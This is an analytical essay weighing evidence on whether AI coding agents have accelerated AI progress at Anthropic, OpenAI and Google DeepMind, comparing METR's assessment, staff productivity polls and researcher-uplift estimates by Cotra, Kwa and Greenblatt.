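AI progress has sped up before without much help from agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Around that time, labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

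The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had earlier. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each lab seems to have sped up only once. If coding agents had caused a second doubling, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as they originally were.

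This explanation fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. METR attributes the current pace mainly to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's. Later scores could help decide between the two explanations. If agents are the cause and keep improving, Anthropic's scores should rise even faster, and the growth in OpenAI's should accelerate again, since its researchers also use agents heavily. If both companies have only adopted a better training method, their scores are more likely to keep rising at the present rate.

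Part of the change could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR's data on unreleased models make this unlikely and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, so its size could explain some of the jump.

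Two of the unreleased models may also add little independent evidence of a trend. They have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speedup

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own progress as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Scores on the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

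In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster launches. Someone who thinks friction is decisive would instead expect heavy use without faster progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is much looser than Anthropic's definition, under which people have no part in the work.

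Both statements could be true. Suppose improvements take 40 percent more work to find than they did a year ago, and AI lets the same researchers do 40 percent more work. The index would keep rising at the old rate, but without AI the rate would have fallen by almost 30 percent. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress hadn't sped up. This explanation is very hard to test, because the lab would have to take agents away from some of its researchers for months and measure how fast they worked.

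The lab's pace may also have changed between the two statements. Google released four Gemini 4 models during the autumn, at least one of them after the October report, and it could easily add the newer ones to its index. The number of releases is not enough to show whether the pace changed, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also used different indexes, and an index can miss progress if its benchmarks are too easy or measure the wrong abilities. Outsiders can check the effect of this difference by scoring both companies' public models on one index over the same period. They would need access to unreleased models for a full comparison, because those models raised the estimate for Anthropic.

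Google DeepMind may be getting less out of its agents. Several of its engineers complained in the summer that the lab had given AI coding too low a priority. One told Fortune that Google usually responds to problems with a huge reorganization that moves computing power and priorities around. A reorganization in August could have interrupted research at first and helped only after the October report. The lab could test this explanation with data it already has. If adoption problems are the reason, teams that let agents merge more work without human involvement should be improving their part of the model faster than teams with the same agents and older rules. If every team is improving at the same steady pace, the cause is something else, perhaps the lab's chips or its ideas.

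Both companies have incentives to make the claims they make. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a lab that reports no speedup gives regulators less reason to intervene. Nobody can measure how much these motives mattered, but an outside team with METR's access could at least repeat the measurement at Google DeepMind.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double a lab's overall progress, AI has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

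The estimate starts from the two sources of better models, training compute and better algorithms. Training compute isn't growing faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply a share s of the total, they must now improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast for the total to double. The factor is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. The assumptions here are that growth in training compute stayed the same and that AI caused nearly all of the doubling.

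Researchers also need computing power to test algorithms. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that

algorithmic progress = labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its old trend, doubling the speed of AI progress requires 4 times as much labor, and tripling it requires 9 times as much. These figures assume that the speedup equals the increase in labor raised to the power of 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested an exponent of 0.55, which would lower them to 3.5 and 7.4 times.

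Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A lab that moves twice as fast uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, but it doesn't hire people any faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, but calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to the uplift of roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. The agreement could be a coincidence, because staff can misjudge their own speed and Cotra raised the estimate from 4–9 to 10 by judging how quickly ideas run out.

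Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than nine extra colleagues per researcher, because ten people have to coordinate and so get less than ten times as much done as one. Time lost to reviews and approvals would already have lowered the figure, so if 10 is right, friction can't be cancelling most of the benefit of agents.

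The estimated labor uplift is much lower if Anthropic's progress sped up less than METR's main estimate. If progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, METR's lower estimate, and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then AI added 32 percent to the old pace. Algorithms then have to improve only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, and squaring that gives a labor uplift of 2.2 to 2.7, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. METR's published estimates are therefore compatible with researchers working anywhere from a little over twice as fast to ten times as fast.

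Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the pace of progress doubled although training compute didn't grow faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labor hardly helps unless compute growth also speeds up. It doesn't rule out the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will stop the speedup at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so a lab couldn't discover them early however much labor it had.

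### What staff reported and what their code implies

In a March 2026 survey by Anthropic, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this among the best evidence that AI is contributing to AI progress, but adds that the figure is probably too high.

Greenblatt also had doubts, which he explained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the fourfold gain were real, he would expect much more powerful AI far sooner, but he wasn't ready to change his forecast based on a poll. He asked Anthropic to specify what "more productive" meant and explain why it believed the answers. He suggested that a third party interview staff and managers instead.

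Anthropic's own statements gave Greenblatt some support. In April the company said that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling and that AI sped up engineering more than research judgment. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in labor should have speeded up research and development by

4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

if computing power stayed the same. The staff's estimate and the company's can both be right only if computing power limits progress more than the formula assumes, or if much of the extra output wasn't worth much. Events have since moved towards the higher estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's main finding.

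In a report on its survey of AI use, METR (2026) explains why speed is a poor measure of value. If an agent builds a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the engineer works ten times as fast. But if the chart is worth only an hour of the engineer's time, the lab has gained nothing. Speed can also understate the benefit, because AI makes some valuable work possible for the first time. METR thinks overstatement is the larger problem, so it also asked people about the value of their work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that measures such as the share of work done by AI are almost useless because AI changes which work a company does.

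A randomized trial would avoid relying on self-reports, but heavy adoption makes such trials harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its early-2025 trial, it cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who used several agents at once. METR thinks developers now gain more from AI but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much. Kwa notes that many developers also preferred not to work without AI. A lab would have the same trouble finding a comparison group among its own researchers.

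Kwa's estimate avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. It is the lowest of the four in the table.

| Estimate | Period | What it is based on | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff poll | March 2026 | Employees' view of their output | 4 (median) |
| Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code, counting only help with coding | About 2.5 |
| Informal staff reports | Autumn 2026 | Employees' view of their speed | About 12 |
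| Cotra | October 2026 | Labor needed to double progress | About 10 |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each estimate covers. If AI also makes work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, the result of Kwa's simplest model rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Dates matter too. With the 45-fold increase in code that Anthropic's filing gives for the third quarter, Kwa's simplest formula yields

45^0.5 ≈ 6.7

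which is much closer to Cotra's figure. This is only a rough calculation, but it does suggest that the poll and Kwa's estimate may already be out of date. The filing may count code differently, and an increase that large probably includes a good deal of code that nobody would have missed.

### Better scores and better research

All of this evidence depends on benchmark scores, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR is unsure how well they reflect broader ability. Many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are also close to saturated. Labs can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, so the pace of improvement on those tasks could double while models improve much more slowly at choosing research directions. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that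 are harder to check.

METR published more evidence two weeks after its assessment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its capability tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both are small parts of research, but lab researchers have to design good tests all the time.

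Judgment seems to be improving where results come quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, and expresses it as a compute multiplier, roughly how much computing power good choices are worth. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points that models gained on Epoch AI's index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8). This is evidence against the view that models are improving only at execution. But the tasks run on a single GPU and produce scores quickly and with little noise. The forecasts in *TasteVal* also assume that the ability to decide which problems are worth solving improves at the same rate, which the experiment doesn't test.

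Even if AI hasn't improved at open-ended work, a faster rise in AECI would still be a benefit of adoption. Anthropic wanted models that score better on coding and mathematics, and it got them sooner. Slow progress in judgment limits what the lab can automate next, but it doesn't show whether the lab made good use of the AI it already had.

Narayanan's production-progress paradox is a more direct challenge, because it concerns what happens when everyone produces more. Suppose a lab's researchers pick ideas at random from a pool of 1,000. In 500 tests they try about 390 different ideas, since some come up more than once. If each researcher runs three times as many tests, the lab runs 1,500 but tries only about 780 different ideas, twice as many as before. If everyone also asks the same model for suggestions and it keeps proposing the same 300 ideas, the lab still runs 1,500 tests but tries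 fewer than 300 different ideas, which is fewer than it tried without AI.

A reader of Kwa's analysis described something similar at work. The reader's team could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how highly OpenAI values its coding agents, but it measures an input to research rather than the output.

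METR's assessment is the best evidence that the paradox hasn't stopped progress at Anthropic, because AECI measures the models the whole lab produces rather than each person's output. Repeated ideas may still have wasted a good part of the extra work. Google DeepMind's steady index fits the paradox better, although the index would also be steady if research had become harder.

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for research automation because benchmark scores may not reflect how much work AI really does, or whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

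### How the predictions have held up

The early-adopter view is most accurate about how soon progress would speed up. Anthropic's engineers began using agents that could run code in 2025, and by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Even if they were actually improving only 1.4 times as fast, the benefit came much sooner than it did for factory owners who adopted electric motors. Anthropic also changed some of its review procedures within months, although the normal-technology view predicted that old procedures would last for years.

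Full delegation has taken longer than the early-adopter view suggests. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research in August but did none of it fully autonomously. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Human review also remained a bottleneck, as the normal-technology view predicted, but it evidently didn't prevent the lab from speeding up.

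The normal-technology view also predicted that progress would increase much less than output per researcher. At Anthropic, engineers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter, while progress roughly doubled. But this gap could arise without friction. In Kwa's simplest model, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, because coding is only half the job. Greenblatt's formula converts that into a 1.8-fold speedup of research and development, because experiments also need computing power. Neither calculation includes friction such as slow reviewers or outdated procedures, yet the result is close to METR's figure of 1.9. METR's figure also includes progress from training compute, so the two aren't fully comparable, but even a well-organized lab should expect a large gap between code and progress.
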